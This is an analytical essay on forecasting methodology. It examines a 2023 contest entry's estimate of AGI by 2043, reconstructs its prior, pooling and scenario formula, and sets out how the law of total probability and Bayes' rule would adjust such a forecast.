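# Forecasting AGI by 2043 with probability-weighted economic and policy scenarios

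## What is being forecast, and where does the starting probability come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Forecasters usually give a probability that it will arrive before a chosen year. Many of them work from technical trends, such as growth in the computing power that developers use to build and run AI. Another method is to start with a probability from technical work and adjust it for economic and political conditions. A recession could cut off investment, a government could ban the technology, or cheap labour could leave firms with little reason to automate. The fullest example of this method is a 2023 essay by the forum user srhoades10, who started with a 24.8% probability of AGI by 2043 and lowered it to 13.86% after considering 28 such possibilities.

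Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready by Christmas. The builder finished six of the last ten jobs on time, so the family starts at 60%. This is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the particulars (the 2023 essay calls it the base rate). The tiles may come late, which is a scenario with its own probability, say 30%. The family may also feel that tiles matter less than plumbing and give them a weight of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. If the tiles do come late, for example, the chance of a finished kitchen by Christmas might be 20%. The family needs this conditional probability to work out how far to lower its 60% if the tiles are late, because the weight shows only how important the tiles seem.

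### The contest

The essay was an entry in a competition. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on either the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Two thirds of the marks depended on whether an entry changed a judge's mind. The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

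Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, counted 135 submissions. The essay was not among the six winners, though Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

An earlier, larger competition opened in September 2022, when the Future Fund, a philanthropy that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, put the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043 at 20%. Beckstead had combined several rough models into this personal estimate and described it only as fair betting odds. Anyone who moved the figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000, and a move below 3% or above 75% would win the full $1.5 million. FTX then filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead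 wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

### Capability or outcome

For the contest, AGI meant AI that people could train, quickly and at modest expense, to do almost every economically or strategically valuable task for about what a human costs. This definition concerns capability, so if a laboratory could train such a system in December 2042, the answer to the contest's question would be yes, even if no firm had yet bought it.

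The Future Fund's definition was more demanding. Beckstead described a hypothetical world in which, for any job a person can do, some program does it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one that world would undergo.

The essayist's tests resemble the Future Fund's. The contest allowed this because it welcomed entries about related concepts. Some tests concern whether programs can do almost any human task at a price competitive with a liveable wage in a rich country, or can run businesses and conduct research. Others concern outcomes, such as durable growth in world product of about 6% a year, against the 4% that the essayist takes as the average since 1900. The world economy doubles in about 18 years at 4% growth and in about 12 years at 6%. Another outcome is a fall of 40% or more in the labour of a large sector.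 The essayist's model for this is agriculture, which fell from over half of the workforce in leading nations around 1750 to under 5% by 2000, though that took 250 years rather than the 20 years in the essayist's test.

Economic statistics are awkward evidence of AGI because they do not show what caused a change in the economy. The essay also counts lasting growth of zero or below as a qualifying outcome, presumably to cover an economy that AGI has wrecked. A long slump without AGI would meet the same criterion, and elsewhere the essay treats a long slump as a reason to expect AGI later.

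The choice between capability and outcome largely decides how much economics and policy can matter. If an outcome counts only when AI causes it, then

P(outcome by 2043) = P(capability by 2043) × P(outcome by 2043, given capability by 2043).

Suppose the first factor is 25% and the second 40%. Then the answer to the contest's question is 25%, and the probability of meeting the essayist's outcome tests is 10%. Cheap labour abroad, a taste for human-made goods and taxes on the sale of AI services mainly affect the second factor, since they influence whether firms and customers use a system that already exists. They affect the first only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for research. A deep recession or a ban on development would lower both. So a forecaster who requires deployment has much more reason to discuss labour markets and tax at length than one who answers the contest's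 question as written.

This is a problem for the prior, because the essayist built it from forecasts that mostly concern the first factor and then adjusted it with scenarios that mostly concern the second.

### Four forecasts behind the 24.8%

None of the four forecasts was for 2043, so the essayist moved each of them there with a single rule. If an author writing in year S gave a probability p for some later year Y, the rule gives

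p × (2043 − S) / (Y − S).

Every calendar year, in other words, adds the same number of percentage points.

The essayist gave the heaviest weight, 0.4, to a forecast about dangerous systems rather than general ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable before 2070 to build AI that makes plans, understands how power over people would affect those plans, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He deliberately set this bar below AGI. The essayist multiplied the 65% by 80%, the chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, and got 52%. Counting from 2022, 21 of the 48 years to 2070 fall before 2043, and 21/48 of 52% is 22.75%. The essay gives 21.9%, which is 21/48 of 50%. Correcting this error raises the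 prior from 24.8% to 25.1%.

The incentives factor also overlaps with the essay's later scenarios. One of them involves weak incentives to automate, so the prior already includes part of a scenario it should precede.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, the organisation's term for AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Her 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford that much. Its median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, with probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had also loosened the definition to include AI that automated most of machine-learning research and engineering, enough to speed up AI progress many times over, because she expected the wider upheaval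 to follow quickly. The essayist took the 50% for 2040 and extrapolated linearly to 58.3% for 2043. Cotra's own figures for 2040 and 2050 imply about 53%.

The third input was a lower bound, not a point estimate. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he was moderately confident that the probability of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the claim as ≥10% by 2036. The essayist treated this lower bound as a point estimate and scaled it to 13.5%. In *AI Timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky later gave probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Linear interpolation between the 2036 and 2060 figures gives roughly 22% by 2043.

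Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy has the definition closest to the contest's: programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Its method is very different from those of the other three. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they knew only that AI research began in 1956, how much effort had gone into it since, and that it had not yet produced AGI.

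The calculation starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance of an event that has never happened. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, this is 1/66, and the chance of success at some point in the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejected that answer because the same rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. He looked at other ambitious technologies and settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300. The formula becomes 1/(n + 300), and the probability of AGI by 2036 drops to about 4%. Counting researchers' working years or compute in place of calendar years gives higher probabilities, because both have grown so fast. His weighted average was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

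The essayist started from 5.7%, a figure described as conditional on AGI being impossible before 2023, instead of the report's 8%, and scaled it to 8.2%. Scaling the 8% the same way would have given 11.5% and raised the prior by about 0.7 percentage points.

With weights of 0.4 for Carlsmith and 0.2 for each of the others, the sum is

(0.4 × 21.9%) + (0.2 × 58.3%) + (0.2 × 13.5%) + (0.2 × 8.2%) = 24.8%.

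The weights reflect how far the essayist agreed with each author's reasoning. The essayist gave Carlsmith the most weight for considering incentives and society's response. Cotra got less for assuming that today's methods plus more compute would suffice, and Davidson got less because his model's result depends heavily on one input, the first-year chance, as he says himself.

These four estimates are hardly independent. All four forecasters worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith wrote that his 65% came partly from Cotra's and Davidson's investigations, and Davidson thanked the other three for comments. Open Philanthropy also told entrants that its published work on AI, including the work of these four, broadly represented the judges' views. The essay's prior is therefore close to an average of what the judges' own organisation had already published and, as expected, falls in the middle of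 the judges' range. Averaging the four estimates would not remove any error they share.

### Does the arithmetic matter?

Adding the same number of percentage points every year cannot be right for long, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. At a constant yearly increase, Cotra's forecast would reach 100% in 2058, Carlsmith's in 2114, Karnofsky's in 2216 and Davidson's around 2300, even though Davidson reserved some probability for AGI being impossible.

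The usual repair is to work with the chance of AGI in each year, given that it has not arrived before. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains in its account of Davidson's model, one multiplies together the chances of no AGI in each successive year and subtracts the product from 1. If the yearly chance is constant, the essay's scaling rule becomes

1 − (1 − p)^((2043 − S)/(Y − S)).

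Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI gives 1 − 0.5^(21/18), or about 55%, for Cotra and 27% for Carlsmith. Carlsmith's figure is higher than before because a constant yearly chance puts more of the probability into the early years, when AGI is less likely to have arrived already.

A constant yearly chance is still a simplification. Cotra's 2022 figures imply a yearly chance of about 2% up to 2030, 4.4% from then to 2036, 6.3% to 2040 and 2.2% in the decade after. She explained that spending on training was rising fast from a low base and could not keep doing so. If the boom had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, inputs and the cumulative probability would both grow more slowly. If each calendar year counts as a trial, Davidson's yearly chance declines slowly throughout, because each failure is a little evidence that the problem is hard.

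When an author gives figures for dates before and after 2043, the safest way to estimate the 2043 figure is to interpolate between them. The table compares the three approaches.

| Forecast | Figure the essay used | Essay's rule, 2043 | Constant yearly chance, 2043 | Between the author's own dates, 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 52% by 2070 | 21.9% | 27% | 23% (one date only, so the essay's rule, corrected) |
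| Cotra | 50% by 2040 | 58.3% | 55% | 53% |
| Karnofsky | 10% by 2036 | 13.5% | 13% | 22% (later figures) |
| Davidson | 5.7% by 2036 | 8.2% | 8% | 9% (from 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100) |
| Weighted average | | 24.8% | 26% | 26% |

Individual entries move by as much as eight points, but the average barely moves. This is partly luck, because Cotra's figure falls while Karnofsky's rises and the two carry equal weight.

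The essayist combined the four using a weighted arithmetic mean, which suits someone who thinks one of the four is right but does not know which. A common alternative is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, where odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. One raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, and converts the product back into a probability. One advantage of this method is that if new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether the forecasters update before or after pooling, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean with fixed weights. The geometric mean also gives more influence to forecasts near zero. With equal weights, forecasts of 1% and 50% combine to 25.5% under the arithmetic mean and about 9% under the geometric mean of the odds. For the essay's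 four inputs and weights, the geometric method gives 21.5%.

A third approach is to base the weights on evidence. Davidson did this with the rival models in his own report, reducing a model's weight more if it had assigned a higher probability to AGI before 2020. This can't be done with a single number from each of four authors, so the essayist's weights remain subjective. They matter little here, because equal weights would give 25.5%.

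Reasonable rules for scaling and pooling put the prior somewhere between 21% and 26%. The sources have far more influence, with individual forecasts ranging from 8.2% to 58.3%. If the remaining weights are rescaled, dropping Davidson raises the prior to 28.9% and dropping Cotra lowers it to 16.4%. Cotra's forecast has a fifth of the weight but supplies nearly half of the total, 11.7 of the 24.8 points, although the essayist thought its central assumption too large to deserve much weight. Using her 2020 median of 2050 instead of her 2022 revision would lower the prior by four points to 20.8%, a slightly larger change than switching from arithmetic to geometric pooling. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over arrival dates. The gap between 8% and 58% is disagreement of that kind, and it is much larger than an error of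 a point or two in the 24.8%.

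## How does the 2023 essay turn 28 scenarios into one number?

The essayist gave each of the 28 scenarios a probability, a weight and a sign. The 18 tailwinds, which would make AGI by 2043 more likely, have a plus sign, and the 10 headwinds, which would make it less likely, have a minus sign. A formula turned these into a single percentage. The essayist ran it 100,000 times, randomly varying the probabilities and weights, and got a low of 5.14%, a median of 10.21% and a high of 15.23%. The essayist then combined these results with the 24.8% prior, counting the scenario results for three quarters and the prior for one quarter. The final median is 13.86%, with a low of 6.98% and a high of 20.67%.

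The essayist worked this way for two main reasons. First, nobody can say in advance what AGI will look like, so it seemed safer to ask which tasks AI would have to master and what would happen to the economy. Second, firms may not automate work even when machines can do it. The essayist cites an estimate that in 2017 machines could have done $2.7 trillion of the world's $5.1 trillion of manufacturing labour. Since people were still doing that work, the essayist inferred that investment, business habits and incentives also affect automation. The essayist thought the technical forecasts behind the prior mostly left these factors out.

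### Fifteen scenarios about what AI can do

Just over half of the scenarios concern capabilities, and all of these are tailwinds. The one that counts most is that someone develops a new form of AI as important as reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and reward). The essay gives this a 75% probability, because reinforcement learning matured within about 20 years and interest in the field is growing. Its weight is 0.6, because an AI that needed much less data, or could learn basic rules such as the laws of physics, would make AGI far more likely, but the existing kinds of AI may turn out to be enough.

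Twelve of the fifteen cover specific kinds of work: cooking, haircutting, car repair, construction, healthcare, contracts and running a business. For each, the essay assesses how far AI could rely on explicit rules, expert knowledge, physical handling, data and information about outcomes. Cooking does well because the internet has many recipes with ratings, but haircutting does badly because there are plenty of pictures of finished haircuts and no record of how the scissors and comb moved.

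Most of the desk-based work therefore got high probabilities. The essayist gave 95% to the digital side of cooking and to routine contracts, 85% to building design and 67% to healthcare. Planning a construction project got 36%, because permits and building codes differ from town to town, and the digital sides of car repair and haircutting got 32.5% and 20%. The probabilities for physical work were much lower, at 58.3% for cooking, 15% for car repair and 10% each for haircutting and construction. Forming and operating a business got 10.5%. A program can learn Go by playing millions of games, but it can't restart a failed company, and outsiders rarely learn which decision caused the failure.

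The weights reflect how much a success would help elsewhere. Writing recipes has a weight of only 0.05, because AI could nearly do it already and success would change little. The physical side of cooking has a weight of 0.4, since a robot that could crack eggs and peel carrots could probably do many other jobs.

The two remaining capability scenarios are more abstract. One is that researchers will agree on performance measures for AI (15%, weight 0.1). The other is titled "More nAIs are required for AGI", where an nAI is a narrow AI built for one kind of task. The essayist counted it as a tailwind, despite a title that suggests a headwind, because its 16.8% is the chance that developers will build twenty new narrow systems and combine the ones that matter.

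Some of these percentages are not quite probabilities. For the physical side of cooking, the essayist estimated 80% for simple jobs such as flipping burgers, 65% for sorting and dispensing ingredients, and 30% for delicate work, then averaged them to get 58.3%. If the three were independent, the chance that AI masters at least one would be about 95%, and the chance of all three about 16%. The average is the expected share of the three groups that AI will master, which is reasonable to estimate but is not the probability of any particular event.

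The same shortcut appears in the business scenario. The essayist thought that either of two breakthroughs would be enough, gave them probabilities of 10% and 20%, and averaged these to 15%. If the breakthroughs are independent, the chance of at least one is 28%. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of a capable AI negotiator gives 19.6%, which should have been the scenario's probability instead of 10.5%.

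### Thirteen scenarios about economics and policy

This group includes all ten headwinds and three tailwinds. The last column of the table shows each scenario's probability multiplied by its weight, a rough measure of how much the scenario can contribute.

| Scenario | Direction | Probability | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work keeps moving to cheaper labour abroad, and poorer countries keep industrialising | Headwind | 88% | 0.7 | 0.616 |
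| Developers improve existing narrow AI instead of building new kinds | Headwind | 65% | 0.3 | 0.195 |
| Severe recession or long-lasting slow growth | Headwind | 36% | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| Taxes on AI profits, or limits on selling AI products | Headwind | 60% | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| Skilled professions keep creating work that AI does not do | Headwind | 70% | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Worried consumers spend less and drag down the economy | Headwind | 20% | 0.25 | 0.050 |
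| Government spending or debt displaces private investment or weakens the economy | Headwind | 18% | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Legal action over AI ownership or monopolies | Headwind | 40% | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Customers keep buying goods made by people | Headwind | 40% | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Governments make AI a public good, which weakens the incentive to innovate | Headwind | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Basic AI research spreads to more kinds of project | Tailwind | 80% | 0.25 | 0.200 |
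| AI causes lasting unemployment, and firms invest the savings in more AI | Tailwind | 30% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Firms automate fading technologies, such as petrol-car repair | Tailwind | 1% | 0.35 | 0.0035 |

Outsourcing is the largest headwind. Its product of 0.616 is 44% of the headwinds' total of 1.39, while the four government scenarios (taxes, spending, legal action and public ownership) together make up 15%. The essay's low answer therefore depends much more on its view of cheap labour than on its view of taxes and lawsuits.

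The last row covers firms' weak incentive to automate the repair of petrol cars, which the essayist attributes to electric cars replacing them. The essay's summary lists this weak incentive among the headwinds, but the calculation strangely treats it as a tailwind with a 1% chance of happening. The choice of sign affects the answer a good deal.

### Reconstructing the formula

Rhoades, the essayist, published the formula as an image, which text copies of the essay leave out, and did not explain it in words. The essay links to code on GitHub, but that project is not among those pinned to Rhoades's profile. The forum's list of entries to the Open Philanthropy contest shows no comments on the essay, so the formula was not discussed there either. The account below is therefore a reconstruction, and the real formula may differ.

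The most natural candidate is a signed weighted average. One multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the tailwinds, subtracts the headwinds, and divides by the sum of all 28 weights:

result = (sum of p × w for tailwinds − sum of p × w for headwinds) / (sum of all w).

With the listed values, the tailwinds come to 1.959, the headwinds to 1.394 and the weights to 7.5. Subtracting the headwinds from the tailwinds and dividing by the weights gives 0.565/7.5, or about 7.5%.

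This is below the published median of 10.21%, but most of the gap comes from the random draws. The Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method* describes this kind of calculation, known as Monte Carlo, as bringing chance into a forecast through random sampling. In each of the 100,000 runs, the essayist drew every probability and weight from a range between half and twice its listed value, with all values equally likely. No probability could exceed 100%, and no weight could exceed 1.

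Each range runs from half the listed probability to double it, capped at 100%, so the sampling raises low probabilities and lowers high ones on average. A scenario listed at 20% varies between 10% and 40%, with an average of 25%, while one listed at 88% varies between 44% and 100%, with an average of 72%.

This reduces outsourcing, the largest headwind, the most. The upper limit also constrains its weight of 0.7, and its average contribution drops from 0.616 to 0.486. Many tailwinds have low probabilities, and their contributions rise. The average total for tailwinds rises by 23% and the total for headwinds by 14%, which brings the result to about 9.3%. If the code instead drew from the full doubled range and replaced any value above the limit with the limit itself, the result would be about 9.7%.

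Both figures are close to 10.21%, but not close enough to show that the reconstruction is exactly right. Two other simple formulas fit much worse. Dividing by the number of scenarios instead of the total weight gives about 3% after sampling, and dividing by the tailwind weights alone gives about 14%.

The reconstruction also fits the published spread. Its draws have a standard deviation of about five points, and the published low and high figures lie 5.1 points below the median and 5.0 points above it. The essayist does not say which percentiles these figures represent, but if they are one standard deviation from the median, about a third of the draws fell outside the published range.

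That range is probably too narrow even as a measure of the essayist's own uncertainty. The essay describes a separate draw for each scenario, so a high draw for one tends to cancel a low draw for another. But errors of judgement often run in the same direction. An essayist who is too gloomy about economics in general, for example, would set every headwind probability too high. Lowering all ten headwind probabilities by a quarter raises the reconstructed result from 7.5% to 12.2%, and raising them by a quarter, capped at 100%, lowers it to 3.8%. A shared error of this size therefore covers most of the distance between the published low and high.

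Separate draws also ignore links between events. The essayist described the 18% for government spending as conditional on AI causing, or seeming likely to cause, large-scale unemployment. Yet a run that draws a high probability of unemployment is no more likely to draw a high probability of the spending it would provoke. Forecasters had recognised this problem by 1966, when, according to the Millennium Project, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the cross-impact method by asking whether a forecast could be based on how people think future events may interact.

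### What a signed average does to a forecast

If the essay used this formula or something close to it, the result can be negative, which is impossible for a probability. If all ten headwinds were certain to happen and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give (1.959 − 2.6)/7.5, or −8.55%. Even with the essay's own inputs, roughly 3% of the random draws would probably be negative.

The result also cannot exceed 65%, or 4.9/7.5. It would reach that limit if every tailwind were certain and every headwind impossible. AI would then have mastered all seven kinds of work, researchers would have found a new form of AI, and there would be no serious recession and no new tax on AI. The limit comes from the headwinds' weight, which stays in the denominator whether or not the headwinds happen, rather than from any doubt a forecaster might still have about AGI by 2043.

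For the same reason, a forecaster who considers a headwind and rules it out ends up with a lower forecast than one who never thought of it. Setting all ten headwinds to 0% gives 26.1%, while deleting them gives 40%.

Adding a tailwind, a development that would make AGI more likely, can lower the forecast. A new tailwind raises the average only if its own probability is above the current average. In the essay, the chance that firms will automate fading technologies is 1%, so including it lowers the forecast from 7.9% to 7.5%.

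Removing outsourcing has a much larger effect, raising the result from 7.5% to 17.4%. Some of this is justified, because the essayist considered outsourcing the most important obstacle. But the size of the effect also depends on how the list is divided. The 88% is an average of three judgements about labour, growth and industrial policy in different countries. If the essayist had listed them as three headwinds, each with the same weight of 0.7, the result would have been −7.5%. A careful forecaster would presumably have divided the weight between them, but the formula does not require this, and no natural rule determines what counts as one scenario. The essayist gave cooking two entries, construction three and healthcare only one.

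The most serious problem is that the forecast depends on how a scenario is worded. An 88% chance that outsourcing continues is the same belief as a 12% chance that it doesn't, so both wordings should give the same forecast. But with a weight of 0.7, treating it as a headwind at 88% gives 7.5%, while treating it as a tailwind at 12% gives 16.9%.

Changing a headwind with probability p into a tailwind with probability 1 − p removes a deduction of p × w and adds (1 − p) × w, where w is the scenario's weight. The numerator therefore rises by w, and the result rises by w/7.5. For outsourcing, the increase is 0.7/7.5, or 9.3 percentage points, regardless of how likely the forecaster thinks outsourcing is.

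The fading-technologies scenario shows the same thing in the other direction. If the essayist had entered it as the summary describes, as a weak incentive that is 99% likely to persist, the result would have been 2.9%. Rewriting all ten headwinds as the chance that each will fail to happen would give 42.2%, well above the prior. The same beliefs can therefore support either a large cut or a large increase in the prior.

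A signed average makes more sense as an index of how favourable conditions look. Businesses often score options this way, and such a score can be negative without contradiction. It could help a forecaster see that cheap labour deserves more attention than lawsuits. But a score of 7.5 does not mean a 7.5% chance of AGI, because the essayist never estimated how likely AGI would be with and without each scenario.

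### Blending the result with the prior

The final step is easier to check, because the essay states its weights. For the median,

(0.25 × 24.8%) + (0.75 × 10.21%) = 13.86%,

which matches the published answer. The essayist gave the scenarios three times the weight of the prior because the prior came from work on technical development, while the essay mostly considered wider, non-technical matters.

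The scenario list does not support the reason given for the three-to-one weighting very well, because that reason applies to less than half of the scenario weight. The fifteen capability scenarios hold 4.05 of the 7.5 units of weight, or 54%, and supply 86% of the tailwind total. Much of the scenario result is therefore a second opinion on technical progress, based on cooking and car repair rather than the compute and research effort that the earlier forecasters looked at. It may be useful as that.

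The choice of weights matters more than most of the individual scenarios. The essayist offers one sentence in support of 0.25 and 0.75 and tests no alternatives. An even split between the prior and the scenario result would give 17.5%, and reversing the weights would give 21.2%.

The essay's published low and high estimates do not follow from its stated method if the prior stays at 24.8%. Blending that prior with the low scenario result of 5.14% gives 10.06%, but the published figure is 6.98%. Blending it with the high result of 15.23% gives 17.62%, but the published figure is 20.67%. The published figures imply a prior of about 12.5% in the low case and 37% in the high case. These are close to half and one and a half times the original, so the essayist evidently varied the prior as well, without describing how. The sampling rule for the scenarios would allow the prior to double, which would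 have put the top of its range near 50%.

This widens the final range from 7.6 points to 13.7. It also pairs a low prior with a low scenario result and a high prior with a high one, so both parts of the forecast have to be wrong in the same direction. That is plausible for technical progress, which affects both, but less so for recessions or taxes.

The scenario formula, as reconstructed, produces a forecast without using the prior, although the essay presents the scenarios as adjustments to it. The final step then moves the prior three quarters of the way towards that forecast. With the published scenario median of 10.21%, the same assumptions about recessions, taxes and cheap labour would raise a prior of 2% to 8.2% and lower a prior of 90% to 30.2%.

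## How should a scenario change the prior?

Probability theory has a procedure that keeps the prior in the calculation throughout, instead of blending it with a separate forecast. The forecaster divides the future into scenarios that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, estimates the chance of AGI in each, and averages those chances, counting each scenario in proportion to its probability. For scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on,

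P(AGI) = P(S₁) × P(AGI given S₁) + P(S₂) × P(AGI given S₂) + …

Combining the scenarios into one forecast uses the law of total probability, which requires the probability of each scenario and the probability of AGI by 2043 given that scenario. The essay gives only the scenario probabilities.

Forecasters can ask for conditional probabilities directly. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) what would follow from several hypothetical test results. One question was how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a larger survey that asked for estimates of harm under specific scenarios of AI progress.

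### A recession that the prior already includes

Take a forecaster who puts AGI by 2043 at 24.8%, sees a 20% chance of a severe recession before then, and believes that such a recession would halve the chance of AGI. If x is the chance of AGI without a recession, the law gives

(0.8 × x) + (0.2 × x/2) = 24.8%,

so x is 27.6%, and the chance of AGI with a recession is 13.8%. The forecaster has split one number into two, and their weighted average is still 24.8%. Nothing has happened to justify a change, because the forecaster knew about recessions before doing the sum. Cutting the 24.8% would count the same risk twice.

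The answer is different if the forecaster who gave the 24.8% assumed no recession, because the figure then applies only to a future without one. The chance of AGI with a recession is half of that, or 12.4%, and the probability-weighted average is 22.3%.

Many priors lie somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that whoever made the prior allowed for a recession with probability q, and a later forecaster thinks the right probability is p. If a recession would reduce the chance of AGI by a proportion r, the correction is

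new forecast = prior × (1 − p × r) / (1 − q × r).

With r at 0.5, a forecaster who raises the chance of a recession from 10% to 20% should lower the 24.8% to 23.5%.

Even the people who made a prior can be unclear about what it includes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledged in 2026 that its documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who starts from one of these forecasts can therefore discount it for a possible government ban without counting the ban twice.

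A forecast based on historical data is harder to adjust for a scenario, because the data already reflect past troubles. Davidson's model relies on the record of AI research since 1956 and of other ambitious technologies, and those years included many recessions. Its yearly chance of success therefore already reflects ordinary economic bad luck, and a discount would be justified only if we expected worse luck than usual.

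Past trends may also already reflect technical obstacles. The AI Futures Project extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies. One of its forecasters thought that AI systems' poor judgement and misalignment might become the bottleneck, but added that these problems have held back the speed-up so far and "should already be priced into" the trend. They would justify a later date only if judgement and alignment improved more slowly than technical skill and became the limiting factor.

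A forecast changes little when an event the forecaster already expected happens. The essay gives an 88% chance that work will keep moving to cheaper labour abroad. Suppose that the 24.8% prior already allows for this, and that AGI is 70% less likely if outsourcing continues than if it stops. By the law of total probability, the chance of AGI is then 64.6% if outsourcing stops and 19.4% if it continues. Learning that it will continue would lower the forecast by only about five points. Even if the end of outsourcing made AGI certain, the chance of AGI with outsourcing would have to be at least 14.5% for the weighted average to remain 24.8%.

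### Evidence that has already arrived

While a severe recession is only a possibility, the forecast is a weighted average of the estimates with and without one. Once a severe recession has begun, only the estimate with one applies, and the forecast in the example drops from 24.8% to 13.8%. News can also make a scenario more likely without settling whether it will happen. If a banking crisis raised the chance of a severe recession from 20% to 50%, the forecast would drop from 24.8% to 20.7%.

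Much of the evidence about AGI has nothing to do with a listed scenario. Bayes' rule covers evidence of every kind, and it is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given AGI by 2043) / P(evidence given no AGI by 2043).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other did.

AI progress in 2026 can serve as the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in an April and May survey expected the best AI at the end of the year to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 18 minutes short of the forecast, with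 more than seven months left in the year.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks progress this fast had a 60% chance in a world heading for AGI by 2043 and a 30% chance in any other world. The likelihood ratio is then 2. A prior of 24.8% has odds of 0.33, and doubling the odds to 0.66 raises the probability to 39.7%.

The same evidence would raise a prior of 2% to 3.9% and a prior of 90% to 94.7%. Under Bayes' rule, evidence for AGI raises every forecast except those at 0% or 100%, and people who started far apart still disagree afterwards. The essay's blending step raises the 2% but lowers the 90%, so it can't represent the effect of any single piece of evidence.

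Once a prior reflects some evidence, the forecaster should not count that evidence again as a tailwind. One member of the AI Futures Project moved their median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster who starts from the mid-2028 date has already counted the faster progress that led to it.

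### Discounting for several headwinds

Ten headwinds that may each happen or not can combine in 1,024 ways, and all 28 of the essay's scenarios can combine in about 268 million. Nobody can estimate a separate chance of AGI for each combination. But if the headwinds are independent, a forecaster can get the same answer with one multiplication per headwind.

Consider a single headwind with probability p that would reduce the chance of AGI by a proportion r. If the prior assumes that it won't happen, the average over both futures is

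prior × (1 − p) + prior × (1 − r) × p = prior × (1 − p × r).

When there are several independent headwinds, the forecaster multiplies the prior by a separate factor for each. This method, the discount rule, also assumes that each headwind reduces the chance of AGI by the same proportion whatever else happens, so two headwinds that each halve the chance would together cut it to a quarter of the prior.

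Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a discount of this form in another entry in the contest, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They assumed that a severe depression happens about once in 200 years, or with a 10% chance in 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI beyond 2043. This gives a 5% chance of derailment, so they multiplied their forecast by 95%. The same factor would reduce a depression-free prior of 24.8% to 23.6%.

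Their 50% is the share of worlds otherwise on course for AGI by 2043 in which a depression would delay AGI past that date. A critic can argue that this is too high by citing how long past depressions delayed other technologies. The essay's 0.5 for a recession or slow growth has no such clear meaning, because the essayist describes a weight only as the relative importance of a scenario.

One can still try reading the weights as proportional reductions. Outsourcing has a probability of 88% and a weight of 0.7, so its factor is 1 − 0.88 × 0.7 = 0.384. The smallest headwind, AI as a public good, has a factor of 0.9975. Multiplying all ten factors gives 0.167, which reduces the prior from 24.8% to about 4.1%. If only outsourcing is left out, the prior falls to 10.8%.

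A cut that deep makes sense only if the prior ignored all ten headwinds. If the prior had fully allowed for them, the 24.8% would be an average over futures with and without them, and dividing it by 0.167 would give the chance of AGI in a future with none. The result is 149%, which is impossible, so either the prior left out a good part of the headwinds or some of the weights are too large to be proportional reductions. The weight for outsourcing is the obvious candidate, because without it the same calculation gives 57%, which is high but possible.

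### One set of inputs, several answers

The table shows how different readings affect the essay's probabilities and weights. The first two rows use the reconstructed signed weighted average, without the random sampling or the final blend with the prior.

| Reading of the weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Relative importance in a signed average of all 28 scenarios | 7.5% |
| The same, with every weight halved | 7.5% |
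| Proportional reductions for the ten headwinds, from a prior that ignores them | 4.1% |
| The same, with every weight halved | 11.5% |
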